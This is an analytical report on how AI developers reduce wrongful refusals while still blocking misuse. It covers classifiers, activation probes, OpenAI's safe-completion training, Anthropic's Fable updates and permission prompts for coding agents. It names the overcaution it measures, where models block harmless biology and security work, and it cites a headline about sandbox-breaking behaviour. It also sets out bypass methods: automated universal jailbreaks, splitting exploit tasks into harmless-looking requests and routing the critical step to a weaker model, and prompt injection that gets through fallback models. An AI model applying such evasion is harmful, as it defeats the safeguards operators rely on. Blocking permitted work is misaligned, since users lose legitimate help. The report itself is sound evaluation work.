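| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
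| Probe, then combined score | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The abstract of *Constitutional Classifiers++* has two versions, with figures for different systems. The earlier version reports a 5.4-fold reduction in compute, a 0.036% refusal rate and over 560,000 attack queries, all for the cascade without the probe. The version that Cunningham and colleagues published at the ICLR conference covers the final system and reports a 40-fold reduction in compute relative to the exchange classifier, a 0.05% refusal rate and over 1,700 hours of attacks.

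The 0.05% comes from a month-long shadow deployment on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, from December 2025 to January 2026. In a shadow deployment, a new system typically scores real requests without acting on them. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the system flagged 0.05% of traffic, or about one in 110 of the escalated exchanges. Because the 0.05% includes any correct flags, it is close to an upper limit on the false positive rate.

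Anthropic calls this an 87% drop in refusals from the original system. That compares 0.05% with the 0.38 points from January 2025, which was measured under different rules on a small sample of conversations. The table gives a fairer comparison, from 0.073% to 0.050%, a drop of about a third. It also shows that refusals rose by nearly 40% between the cascade and the final system. These rates come from different periods and different Claude models, so small differences may not mean much. Still, the last step seems to have undone some of the reduction in refusals of harmless requests in exchange for an eightfold cut in compute.

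The evidence on misses is limited because, despite the large number of attempts, the comparison rests on a handful of bypasses. If the exchange classifier were no harder to break than the separate checks, a result at least this favourable would still occur about one time in four. If the final system were no harder to break than the separate checks, its result would occur about one time in seven. The tests on recorded attacks also favour the probe combination, so the improvement is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

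The saving in computation is much better established. Anthropic estimates that the final system would add about 1% to the computation needed to serve Claude Opus 4, compared with 23.7% for the first generation. This affects overblocking and underblocking indirectly, by making it practical for a developer to check every exchange.

### Probes against cyberattacks

Two other developers have tried probes on requests for help with cyberattacks, where harmful and harmless requests look much more alike. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes work at Google DeepMind that led to probes in Google's live products. The paper's cascade passes requests whose probe score is below a lower threshold, blocks those above an upper threshold, and sends only the rest to a larger model.

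The probe they selected and Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model prompted to act as a classifier, had different weaknesses.

| | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary coding requests wrongly flagged | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security questions wrongly flagged | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Plain requests for attacks missed | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Requests disguised by another model missed | 42.5% | 20.7% |

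Using the probe and sending about 8% of cases to Gemini gave a lower overall error than using either alone, although the margins of uncertainty are wide. This supports Anthropic's finding that a probe and a language model can complement each other. But both missed many of the disguised requests, and Kramár and colleagues say their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of attacks that adapt to the defence.

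They chose the probe's threshold by giving the false-positive rate on ordinary requests ten times the weight of the miss rate. Ordinary requests are so much more common than attacks that a single miss still counts for more than a single wrong block. If one request in 10,000 is an attack, each miss counts about 1,000 times as much as each wrong block.

A newer probe does better. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe built at Reflection AI for the company's model, Beam. It keeps a running memory of the conversation, and its training labels mark the harmful parts of a session rather than the session as a whole. With both monitors set to flag at most 5% of harmless sessions, the probe caught 93.1% of harmful passages, compared with 72.7% for Kimi K3, a large language model that monitored the text.

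Those harmless sessions were deliberately difficult, so the 5% can't be compared directly with Anthropic's 0.05% of all traffic. In a replay of recorded attacks on Beam, the probe would have cut the success rate from 8.27% to 0.56%. But those attackers had no chance to adapt to the probe, and Google's probes did worst against attackers who adapted.

### Bypasses and narrow rules

No tester in Anthropic's programme found a universal bypass of the final system. But Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that experts outside the programme had already found universal bypasses of the two-stage cascade, using automated tools and considerable effort. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (May 2026) reported an automated attack that evaded the deployed classifiers on three Claude models with little loss of the models' abilities. Earlier bypasses had made the model less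 useful to the attacker. Two that Cunningham and colleagues tested cut Claude Opus 4's score on difficult science questions from 74% to 49% and 32%.

Nearly all the evidence in favour of the classifiers comes from Anthropic, which paid the attackers, graded their results with language models and measured refusals on its own traffic. British and American government institutes and the research group FAR.AI also attacked versions of the system, but the paper doesn't report their results separately.

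The low refusal rate is also an average over all users, so the rate among chemists and biologists could be much higher. Anthropic reported rates on chemistry questions for the first generation but not for the second, even though it found that the probe flags harmless science more often.

The first generation's results suggest that broader rules would also raise the average, and a more accurate classifier can't prevent that. Anthropic had to rewrite the rules to let Fable 5 answer more biology questions.

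## OpenAI's safe-completion training: judging the answer instead of the request

Even an accurate classifier outside the model can only block an answer or let it through, including when the question is borderline. OpenAI's safe-completion training, introduced with GPT-5 in August 2025, tries to avoid this by teaching the model itself to leave out the dangerous part of an answer and give the rest. Like Anthropic's fallback to a weaker model, a partial answer limits the consequences of misjudging the user.

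### One question in two wordings

Earlier OpenAI models, such as o3, learned to comply fully or refuse depending on what the user seemed to want. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) shows how this can go wrong. In one example, a user asked for the current, battery, wire length and circuit resistance needed to ignite a small amount of pyrogen, a material common in fireworks, from 25 metres away. o3 answered in full when the question read like a technical exercise, but refused when it began "Tell me how to light a pyrogen at a distance", although the user was asking for the same information.

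The question is dual-use. OpenAI points out in its summary of the work, *From hard refusals to safe-completions*, that the user could be preparing a July 4th display, doing a school project or building explosives. Better judgement of intent wouldn't help much, because the request doesn't contain enough information to tell these users apart. Someone with bad intentions can keep rewording the question until the model answers, while an honest user who words it clumsily is refused.

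Yuan and colleagues say that most high-risk biology questions are dual-use. Under refusal training, safety policy writers have to choose between refusing many legitimate questions and letting dangerous detail through.

### How the training works

Safe-completion training builds on deliberative alignment, an earlier OpenAI method that teaches models to reason about written safety policies before answering. It has a supervised stage and a reinforcement learning stage.

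In the supervised stage, OpenAI gives a reasoning model a request, the safety policy for that kind of request and an instruction to consult it. Another model, which also has the policy, discards examples with unsafe answers. The model in training then learns to produce the remaining reasoning and answers from the request alone, so it has to learn the policy. Deliberative alignment told the model to choose between complying and refusing. The new method gives it three options:

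- **Direct answer:** the model answers in full because the request is harmless.
- **Safe completion:** the model gives general guidance without operational detail, because the policy restricts the content but doesn't forbid it outright.
- **Refusal with redirection:** the model can't safely answer even part of the request, so it declines, briefly explains why and suggests alternatives.

In the reinforcement stage, the model writes answers to safety-related requests and two reward models score them. The safety score *s* is 1 for an answer that fully complies with the policy, 0 for a severe or definite violation, and somewhere in between for a borderline one. The helpfulness score *h* also runs from 0 to 1. The reward is their product:

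*r* = *h* × *s*.

An answer can help directly, by doing what the user asked, or indirectly, by offering useful alternatives or a well-explained refusal. Training gives no reward for a clearly unsafe answer, however helpful it is, and very little for a safe but useless one.

OpenAI also changed its policy on illicit behaviour. Under the old policy, the model refused any request for advice or instructions on wrongdoing, and any request that too closely resembled one. The new policy forbids answers that would materially lower the barrier to a harmful act. The model can now answer a question about how car thieves work with a broad overview of well-known methods. If a user states a harmful intent, such as wanting to blow up a building, the model should refuse to give even general information that the policy would otherwise allow.

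### The fireworks question under both methods

In a simplified version of refusal training, the model gets 1 point for correctly choosing whether to answer or refuse, and 0 otherwise. If it estimates a 30% chance that the fireworks question counts as harmful, a full answer earns 0.7 points on average and a refusal earns 0.3. It therefore answers in full, as it would at any estimate below 50%.

With safe-completion training, the reward depends on what the answer contains. These scores are invented for illustration:

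| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full specifications | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| General guidance and where to find the data | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| Flat refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |

GPT-5 declined to give the numbers and listed what it was withholding. It referred anyone working on a permitted display to the safety standards and the manufacturer's data, and offered to draft a checklist for suppliers or a circuit template without values. This is closer to a refusal with redirection than to a partial answer. On this question, the new method reduces underblocking by withholding more from everyone, including honest pyrotechnicians, who would have got more from o3.

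The reward can also favour mildly unsafe answers. If the full specifications had a safety score of 0.7, their reward would be 0.70, higher than that of the general guidance. A fully helpful answer gets a higher reward than a fully safe one whenever its safety score exceeds the safe answer's helpfulness score. Yuan and colleagues describe the aim as maximum helpfulness "while strictly adhering to safety-policy constraints", but under the formula greater helpfulness can make up for a lower safety score.

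### What OpenAI's experiments found

The controlled experiment compared two versions of a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini. The versions differed only in their safety training. A second comparison used two released models, o3 and GPT-5 Thinking. These models also differ in design, data and general ability, so the controlled experiment is better evidence about the method.

OpenAI tested the models on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. A reasoning model sorted the prompts by apparent intent, labelled each answer safe or unsafe, and scored the helpfulness of the safe answers from 1 to 4. Another grader rated how harmful the answers were.

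| Intent | Safety, controlled | Helpfulness of safe answers, controlled | Safety, GPT-5 Thinking vs o3 | Severity of remaining failures, both comparisons |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Benign | Similar | Small gain | Higher | Fewer moderate, more low or negligible |
| Dual-use | Higher | Small gain | 9 points higher | Fewer moderate, more low or negligible |
| Malicious | Similar | Gain of over 1 point | 10 points higher | Fewer high, more low |

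GPT-5 Thinking's safe answers were also more helpful than o3's for all three kinds of intent.

The large helpfulness gain on malicious prompts is weak evidence of reduced overblocking. On the scale OpenAI used, a flat refusal scores 1, safety education scores 2 and a useful alternative scores 3, so a model can gain a point or two just by refusing more constructively. *ALTSTEER* (2026), an academic method, is designed to produce this kind of gain by steering a model's refusals towards explanations and alternatives without changing which requests it refuses. The benign prompts are more relevant to overblocking, and the gain on them in the controlled comparison was small.

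The helpfulness scores also leave out answers the grader marks unsafe, such as the full specifications o3 gives a pyrotechnician. The scores therefore can't measure what honest users lose when a model stops giving such answers.

OpenAI's human evaluation partly fills this gap, because reviewers compared how helpful the two answers were, whether or not they were safe. It used 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, with three to five external reviewers for each comparison. The reviewers didn't see OpenAI's policy.

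| | Controlled, refusal training | Controlled, safe completions | o3 | GPT-5 Thinking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answers rated safe | 87% | 90% | 85% | 90% |
| Judged more helpful than the other model's answer | 30% | 53% | 32% | 56% |

Safe-completion training also cut the share of answers with the worst safety rating by 33% in the controlled experiment, and GPT-5 Thinking's share was 50% below o3's. When reviewers weighed safety and helpfulness together, they again preferred the safe-completion models. This is the best evidence that the method can reduce both overblocking and underblocking. But the reviewers were judging answers to other people's questions, and a user who needed the missing numbers might have preferred the other answer. The published results also aren't split by intent.

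The severity results are clearest in biology, where OpenAI used 620 prompts. Of o3's unsafe answers, 42.7% carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's. In the controlled biology test, the two versions were equally safe, and the one trained with safe completions scored about half a point higher on helpfulness.

The severity figures are shares of the unsafe answers, so a model could improve them just by adding mild failures. In the controlled experiment, safe-completion training produced slightly more failures on malicious requests about illicit behaviour. Yuan and colleagues think the extra failures were probably mild, which would fit a reward that tolerates small violations. However, on the main set of prompts, they also found a shift towards milder harm when they counted failures as a share of all answers, so the improvement doesn't come only from dividing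 by the number of unsafe answers.

### From GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI kept the approach. In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) says the model should follow instructions unless they fall into categories that "require refusal or safe completion". OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September with the company's new flagship model, uses "safe completion rate" as its main safety measure.

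The name is a little misleading because the measure checks only that the model's answer and actions don't break the policy, so a flat refusal presumably passes. To measure overblocking, OpenAI separately tests whether the model helps with legitimate requests. It reports that Astra did better than GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 on both measures and was less likely to add excessive or judgemental caveats. OpenAI chose difficult prompts and ran the safety tests without the classifiers that run alongside the model in ChatGPT, so the results don't show how often ordinary users get a wrongful refusal.

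OpenAI has also gone back to judging the user to some extent. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) explains that Astra can refuse more dual-use requests from users flagged as potentially high-risk, and that it applies stricter limits to users under 18. These signals give the model information that the fireworks question lacks, and an account's history is probably harder to fake than a good story. But someone OpenAI flags by mistake may get worse answers to many legitimate questions.

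Outright refusals are still important. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cybersecurity bypass tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Safety classifiers and later reviews of misuse provide further protection.

The October 2026 Model Spec groups OpenAI's guidance under five values, one of which is minimising harm. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes this value as respecting firm safety boundaries and accounting for the foreseeable consequences of the model's actions. This fits safe-completion training, which judges answers by what they make possible. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), Mowshowitz found the old and new versions similar in philosophy and practice. He also complained that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach the model little about difficult cases, which is a particular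 problem for dual-use questions. Constantin's *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026) reports that OpenAI says its models "do not yet fully reflect" the new Spec.

### When a partial answer is better than a refusal

The cost rule from the first section can be extended to partial answers. Suppose that a partial answer costs an honest user a fraction *a* of what a refusal would cost them, and gives an attacker a fraction *b* of the harm that a full answer would make possible. For a request that is harmful with probability *p*, a full answer and a refusal cost the same as before, and the expected cost of a partial answer is

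(1 − *p*) × *a* × *C*<sub>block</sub> + *p* × *b* × *C*<sub>miss</sub>.

A partial answer is better than a full one when *p* ÷ (1 − *p*) is above *a* × *C*<sub>block</sub> ÷ [(1 − *b*) × *C*<sub>miss</sub>]. It is better than a refusal when the same ratio is below (1 − *a*) × *C*<sub>block</sub> ÷ (*b* × *C*<sub>miss</sub>). Both can be true only if *a* + *b* is less than 1, meaning that leaving out the detail removes a larger share of the harm than of the value.

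In the first section's example, a miss was 99 times as bad as a wrong block, and the threshold for refusing was 1%. With *a* at 0.3 and *b* at 0.1, the best policy is to answer fully below 0.34%, answer partially between 0.34% and 6.6%, and refuse above that. Honest users whose requests fall between 1% and 6.6% now get some help instead of none, but those between 0.34% and 1% lose detail they would have got before, as the pyrotechnician did.

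An attacker can make partial answers more dangerous by combining several of them. If that raises *b* to 0.6, partial answers are best only between about 0.75% and 1.2%. At 0.7, they are never better than both alternatives.

Refusal training has a similar weakness. An attacker can split a forbidden request into questions that each look harmless and get a full answer to every one, or get everything at once with a convincing enough cover story. Partial answers add risk mainly on requests that a refusal-trained model would have reliably refused. Even on those, a safe-completion model should refuse if the user has stated a harmful purpose.

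Still, the training reward scores one response at a time, so it doesn't account for someone spreading questions across several conversations. OpenAI now has a safeguard, called safety context, that combines warning signs from different conversations. The Astra system card also describes tests in which an attacker reads each answer and adapts over several turns. Astra passes only if it avoids unsafe help in every attempt. This is demanding, since a model that withstood 99% of independent attempts would withstand all of 100 only 37% of the time. Astra did better than earlier models, but a test for harmful responses could still miss a series of answers that are dangerous only in combination.

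### Missing details and the people who judge them

Someone who gets a partial answer may think it is complete and not look elsewhere, as they would know to do after a refusal. A nurse who asks about a dangerous dose could get sensible general advice and not notice that it omits the warning sign that matters for one patient. In the fireworks example, GPT-5 avoids this problem by listing what it left out. The reward encourages such openness by counting a transparent refusal as helpful, but it has no separate penalty for undisclosed omissions. People tend to prefer partial answers to flat refusals, but that preference doesn't show that they notice what is missing.

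Operators can overlook the omissions too. A partial answer doesn't count as a refusal, so the refusal rate can fall while honest users still don't get what they need. The checklists from Zheng and colleagues' independent test are a better measure. In that test, GPT-5.4, a successor to GPT-5, gave about twice as much of the needed information once the user had explained a harmless purpose. Some of the initial omissions may reflect ordinary brevity, but the improvement suggests that asking about the user's purpose would often be more useful than giving a partial answer. However, users can lie about their purpose, so asking brings back some of the problem of judging intent.

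Judging the answer still requires deciding which details are unsafe. In OpenAI's method, a grader model decides this by applying the company's policy. If the grader treats a harmless detail as dangerous, the model being trained learns to withhold it from everyone, and if the grader misses a dangerous detail, the model may get a higher reward for including it. Training against a grader can also teach a model to exploit the grader's mistakes, so high scores from a similar grader are weak evidence of safety.

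The best reply is that the severity grader and the human reviewers worked without OpenAI's policy and still favoured safe completions. That is reassuring for subjects such as car theft, where most people can recognise a useful tip, but less so for biology. OpenAI recruited reviewers with a strong record on "knowledge-worker tasks", and a person can have that record without knowing which missing step would make a dangerous laboratory procedure fail.

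## Fable's classifiers from August to November 2026: narrower rules and separate access for verified users

OpenAI reduced refusals by training its models to give partial answers. Anthropic kept the classifiers around Claude Fable 5 but narrowed what they block in three updates between August and November 2026. It also set up two programmes that give vetted organisations the same model with looser safeguards. Anthropic reported that each update reduced blocks by between 40% and 85%, but blocks can fall either because a guardrail has become more accurate or because it lets more harmful requests through.

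### The biology update of August 7

At launch, Fable's biology classifier blocked almost every question in the field. To narrow it, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, and experts inside and outside the company commented on the new rules. The team then produced new training data from the rules, retrained the classifier, and checked that it still generally blocked harmful requests and dual-use research.

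In Anthropic's testing, biology fallbacks fell by about 85% across its products. If Anthropic ran the old and new classifiers on the same requests, at least that share of the old biology fallbacks were for questions that Fable can now answer, such as what a lab result means. A user's total drop depends on what they ask about. Someone with 40% of their fallbacks in biology would have about 34% fewer fallbacks overall, while a developer blocked only over security would see no change.

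Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still trigger a fallback, so Fable remains unsuitable for professional biology research and drug development. Claude Opus 5 now answers these requests. It is newer than Opus 4.8, which answered them in June, so a wrong block does somewhat less harm. Jokes about overblocking continued. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, quotes an observer who said that Fable "still refuses to answer how babies are made".

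### The September and November updates

Fable 5.1, released on September 1, can search source code for vulnerabilities. It still blocks penetration testing (attacking a system to test its defences), writing exploits, and searching for vulnerabilities in compiled programs. Anthropic treats source code differently because defenders usually have it, while attackers often have only the compiled program.

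According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, Claude Code users can expect about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. Anthropic had a commercial reason to reduce them. Joseph Perla, the founder of a company that routes requests between AI models, says in Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of these interventions.

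Fable 5.2 followed on November 9. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reports about 55% fewer blocks than with Fable 5.1 in Anthropic's early testing. Given falls of 60% in cybersecurity and 40% in biology, cybersecurity must have accounted for about three-quarters of Fable 5.1's blocks if nearly all of them were in those two areas.

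| Update | Reported fall | What the figure counts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| August, biology | 85% | Biology fallbacks across Anthropic's products |
| September, cybersecurity | 60% | Interventions per session in Claude Code |
| November, cybersecurity | 60% | Blocks in early testing on three products |
| November, biology | 40% | Blocks in the same testing |

Multiplied together, these figures would put biology blocks 91% below their level at launch and cybersecurity blocks 84% below Fable 5's, but this is only a rough guide because the figures count different things. A relative fall also doesn't show how often biologists or security workers still get blocked.

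### Four reasons why blocks can fall

An operator may block fewer requests because it has adopted a more permissive policy, its classifier has become better at telling harmless requests from harmful ones, it has reduced its safety margin, or users are sending different requests. The drop in blocks looks the same in all four cases, but the effect on how many harmful requests it misses can be very different.

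Suppose the guardrail in the first section's bell-curve example starts with a threshold of 1, faces no disguised requests, and then blocks 60% fewer harmless requests.

| Reason for the fall | Harmless requests blocked | Harmful requests missed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before the change | 15.9% | 2.3% |
| Smaller margin: the threshold rises to 1.53 | 6.3% | 7.0% |
| Better discrimination: the average harmful score also rises, from 3 to 3.53 | 6.3% | 2.3% |
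| Different traffic: users send fewer borderline requests | 6.3% | 2.3% |
| More permissive policy: some borderline requests are now allowed | 6.3% | 2.3% of what is still forbidden |

Reducing the margin triples the misses, while a better classifier leaves them unchanged. A more permissive policy can give attackers more help without raising the miss rate, because help that the operator now allows no longer counts as a miss. A change in traffic can also reduce blocks while the guardrail stays as strict as before, for example if frustrated biologists stop using Fable.

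An operator can separate these reasons by running the same requests through the old and new classifiers, which rules out a change in traffic. Counting newly permitted kinds of request separately shows the effect of policy. The operator also has to measure misses before and after the change to tell a better classifier from a smaller margin.

### What probably caused each fall

The August update seems to combine a smaller safety margin with a more discriminating classifier. Anthropic's diagram shows the blocking boundary moving through the margin towards the dual-use requests, and the company says the classifier now distinguishes the two kinds of request better. Anthropic also changed the written rules, but mainly to exempt questions it already considered harmless. Without miss rates for both versions, outsiders can't tell how much each change contributed.

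Part of the fall in September certainly came from a policy change, because Anthropic began to allow searches for vulnerabilities in source code. Such searches were most of what the Amazon researchers had got from Fable in June, and Fable 5.1 allows them without any rewording of the request.

Policy directly explains only part of the fall, though. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety report on Fable 5.1, describes a test on purely defensive sessions, which a language model picked out of cybersecurity-related traffic from two older models. The rules already allowed the work in these sessions, such as secure coding and repairing known flaws. Fable 5.1 blocked significantly fewer of them than Fable 5 did, but still more than Opus 5. The test used the same sessions for each model, so differences in traffic can't explain the result.

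The new policy may still have helped indirectly. When finding a flaw was forbidden, a request to repair one was close to the boundary and could fall within the safety margin. Now that finding flaws is allowed, repair requests are further from the boundary. Anthropic gives its revised policy some of the credit. It also says that Fable 5.1's greater cyber abilities led it to choose a wider margin, apparently wider than for Opus 5.

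The November fall is the hardest to explain. Fable 5.2 still blocks penetration testing, exploit writing and most biology research, so there was no obvious policy change on the scale of September's. A better classifier is a plausible cause. But Anthropic also expanded its programme for security workers in October, and any who moved to the less restricted model stopped sending Fable the requests it had been blocking. If the early testing compared live users rather than the same requests, their departure may explain some of the fall.

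### The evidence on misses

Anthropic says that Fable 5.2's safeguards are as robust as Fable 5.1's, and that Fable 5.1's cyber safeguards were comparably robust to Fable 5's. The evidence for the second claim includes a test in which a language model with no safety training plays the attacker. It can send Fable up to 400 requests. Unlike a fixed list of attacks, it can adapt, because it sees which requests the guardrail blocks and can return to an earlier point to try something else. It tries to complete real attack tasks, such as encrypting a victim's files for ransom, and software checks whether it succeeded.

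Anthropic also ran the classifiers on a collection of harmful examples, and Fable 5.1's classifiers flagged essentially all of them. That is reassuring about openly harmful requests, but a test with a near-perfect score can't reveal small differences in robustness between versions.

Outside testers paid by Anthropic found few failures in the classifiers. The testing company 10a Labs sent more than 6,700 prompts and got nothing it could turn into a weapon. Gray Swan, a security company, used an automated attacker to ask 100 harmful and 100 dual-use questions. It got useful information on none of the harmful questions and two of the dual-use ones. With only 100 harmful questions tested, the true miss rate for that attacker could still be about 3%.

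In the most informative test, Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours trying to reproduce exploits for publicly documented vulnerabilities. It never got a working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone, but in four sessions it got one by splitting the task into requests that each looked harmless and using a weaker model for the critical step. Anthropic's policy allowed the separate requests, so even a classifier that applied the policy perfectly would have let them through. Anthropic expects that weaker models could produce comparable results on their own, which would make these gaps less serious.

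Anthropic gave no miss rate for the biology classifier in its August announcement and said only that it still generally triggers where it should. Anthropic does publish both error rates for the model's own refusals, without the classifiers, from a test covering 16 subjects in seven languages.

| Model and setting | Harmful requests that got a harmful answer | Harmless requests refused |
| --- | --- | --- |
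| Fable 5, no system prompt | 3.06% | 0.01% |
| Fable 5.1, no system prompt | 5.33% | 0% |
| Fable 5, Claude.ai | 0.46% | 0.59% |
| Fable 5.1, Claude.ai | 0.47% | 0.34% |

On Claude.ai, wrongful refusals fell by about 40% while the miss rate barely changed. Similar figures for the old and new classifiers, measured on the same requests, would largely settle whether the updates improved the guardrail or only made it more permissive.

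### Vetted users as extra information

An operator can treat a penetration tester and a criminal who send the same words differently only if it knows something about the sender. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program and Life Sciences Verification Program collect that information. In September, the cyber programme offered Opus and Sonnet models with reduced safeguards, while the first life scientists got Claude Mythos 5.1, a version of Fable 5.1 with looser rules for their field. By November, organisations could apply for Mythos through either programme, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

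Bayes' rule shows why vetting helps. The odds that a request is harmful are the overall odds for requests from the same group of users, multiplied by how much more common its score is among harmful requests than among harmless ones. In the bell-curve example, a score of 2.5 is 20 times as common among harmful requests. If one public request in 10,000 is harmful, the odds for a request with that score are about 20 in 10,000, or 0.2%. If vetting reduces the share of harmful requests to one in a million, the chance falls to about 0.002%.

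An operator that treats a miss as about 2,200 times as bad as a wrong block should block any request with more than a 0.045% chance of being harmful. It should therefore block this request from the public and allow it from vetted users, which means setting a different classifier threshold for each group even though it weighs the errors the same way for both.

| | Public | Vetted users |
| --- | --- | --- |
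| Harmful requests per million | 100 | 1 |
| Best threshold | 2.0 | 3.5 |
| Harmless requests blocked | 2.3% | 0.02% |
| Harmful requests missed | 15.9% | 70% |
| Misses per million requests | 16 | 0.7 |

Wrongful blocks nearly disappear for the vetted group. The guardrail also misses most of the group's harmful requests, but the group makes so few that the total number of misses is still much lower than for the public. That low total depends on the vetting, because the guardrail will stop little of what a criminal does after getting in with a false identity or a stolen account.

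Vetting can be useful even if it is less effective than in the example. The request that scores 2.5 becomes worth allowing once harmful requests are about 4.5 times rarer among vetted users than among the public. Vetting whole organisations rather than individuals makes this harder to judge, since one dishonest employee may get the same access as everyone else. A user quoted in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) says the cyber programme lifts safeguards for whole organisations.

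Anthropic's enterprise customers can also use Mythos without joining a programme, through a product called Claude Security. It uses Mythos to scan their code and suggest repairs for a person to review. Customers get the findings but can't give Mythos arbitrary instructions, so Anthropic can limit what the model is used for instead of relying only on what it knows about the user.

### Who pays for verification

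Applicants have to identify themselves and wait, which was enough to deter the software engineer who switched to GLM 5.3 when Claude's safeguards interrupted a security repair. Others can't get access at all. In September, Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of US organisations, although Anthropic said it was working with the government to admit more, including some abroad. A student, an unpaid maintainer of open-source software or a small foreign hospital may have a good reason to ask for access but no institution to vouch for them.

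Customers may also have to accept less privacy, because an operator that allows riskier requests wants to be able to investigate misuse. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* lists mandatory 30-day retention of all traffic among the terms at the June launch, and this requirement applied to Fable as well. In September, Anthropic let eligible customers use Fable without retention until a new system is ready. That system will store the data in the customer's own cloud and, by default, leave any human review to the customer.

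Verification can make blocking worse for honest users who remain unverified. Suppose that one in 1,000 public requests for penetration testing is harmful, and 80% of the honest ones then move to the vetted programme. About one in 200 of the remaining public requests is now harmful. An operator applying the cost rule would have reason to block these requests more strictly, although the remaining honest users are asking for the same things as before.

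### What the public safeguards cost in capability

Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model, so a difference in their scores can show how much the public safeguards reduce performance. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 difficult computing tasks, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%, a gap of between three and four tasks. Each score has a standard error of 1.6 to 2 points, so the gap is only about twice its own standard error if the errors are independent, but both versions attempted the same tasks, which makes the comparison more reliable.

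The tasks emphasise fields such as computational biology, physics simulation, formal proofs and making graphics chips run faster. None of these is cybersecurity, yet a footnote quoted by paddo attributes the gap to Anthropic's "earlier, less precise cyber safeguards", so most of those interventions look like false positives. The word "earlier" suggests that the safeguards released with Fable 5.1 may lower the score by less than five points.

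The five-point gap between Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 can still be a large part of the improvement a user pays for. Opus 5 scored 52.3% on the same test, 8.6 points below Mythos 5.1 and 3.5 points below Fable 5.1. On these figures, the safeguards removed more than half of the model's advantage over Opus 5.

The loss on cyberattack tasks is larger, and Anthropic intends it. Fable's classifiers fired consistently in all the cyber capability tests, so its results nearly matched those of Opus 4.8, the fallback model. With the safeguards off, Mythos 5.1 wrote working exploits for Firefox in 98% of trials, compared with 52% for Opus 5.

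Benchmark scores also depend on how the tester counts blocks. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that Vals AI published two sets of scores for the original Fable 5, one that included the fallback model's answers and one that counted every refusal as a failure. The first set is closer to what people get in Anthropic's own apps, and the second is closer to what developers get when they use Anthropic's API without setting up a fallback.

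Even in the apps, a wrong block can affect more than one answer. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that the conversation stays on Opus after a fallback unless the user switches back, and that switching back may trigger the block again. The classifiers also read files, search results and saved memories, so something the user never typed can trigger a block. Anthropic charges for some blocked requests, including biology requests stopped before any answer appears. It limits these charges to the categories with the lowest false positive rates, which don't include cybersecurity.

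The fallback can also let harm through. In one of Anthropic's prompt injection tests, described by paddo, the classifiers sent 64% of an attacker's requests to a fallback model. Every successful attack came through a fallback answer, and none came through the 2,826 answers from Fable 5.1 itself. The comparison is biased against the fallback, because it received the requests that looked most suspicious. But Anthropic also found that fallback models answered some requests that Mythos 5.1 would have refused, so in those cases blocking Fable caused a miss that the model alone would have avoided.

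## Permission prompts, sandboxes and data-flow rules for coding agents

Fable's classifiers judge requests and answers, but in Claude Code, Claude also runs commands that can delete files or send data over the network. The first guardrail on those commands was the user's approval. Claude could read files freely, but it had to ask before changing a file, running a command or going online. Most users were developers who could read a command and judge its risk, so these permission prompts seemed a reasonable control. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, approval fatigue appeared within weeks, and people paid less attention to each prompt as they saw more of them.

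### Approval fatigue

In early 2026, users approved 93% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. By August they approved 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). These rates alone don't show that users are careless, because if one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a reviewer who never makes a mistake approves 99.9% of them. Anthropic points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, which suggests that they read plans more closely. But people can also reject a plan because they prefer another approach, which is rarely a reason to reject a command that lists files.

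Users' efforts to avoid the prompts are better evidence of fatigue. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets certain commands run without a prompt. A rule for a code formatter does little harm, but Anthropic counts 5% who allow any command and another 43% whose rules allow everything run through an interpreter such as Python. The interpreter rules are nearly as broad, because a Python program can also delete or upload files. About 62% of users had clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands or used the mode that bypasses permission checks, and 25% of interactive sessions started in that mode.

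Each permission prompt for a harmless command is a small overblock, since the agent stops until somebody answers. Users who tire of these prompts turn them off for dangerous commands too, so overblocking causes underblocking. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that user review played a part in 105. In 80 of them the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt gave too little information for the user to judge the command. For example, a prompt for `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it lets whatever is in the script run.

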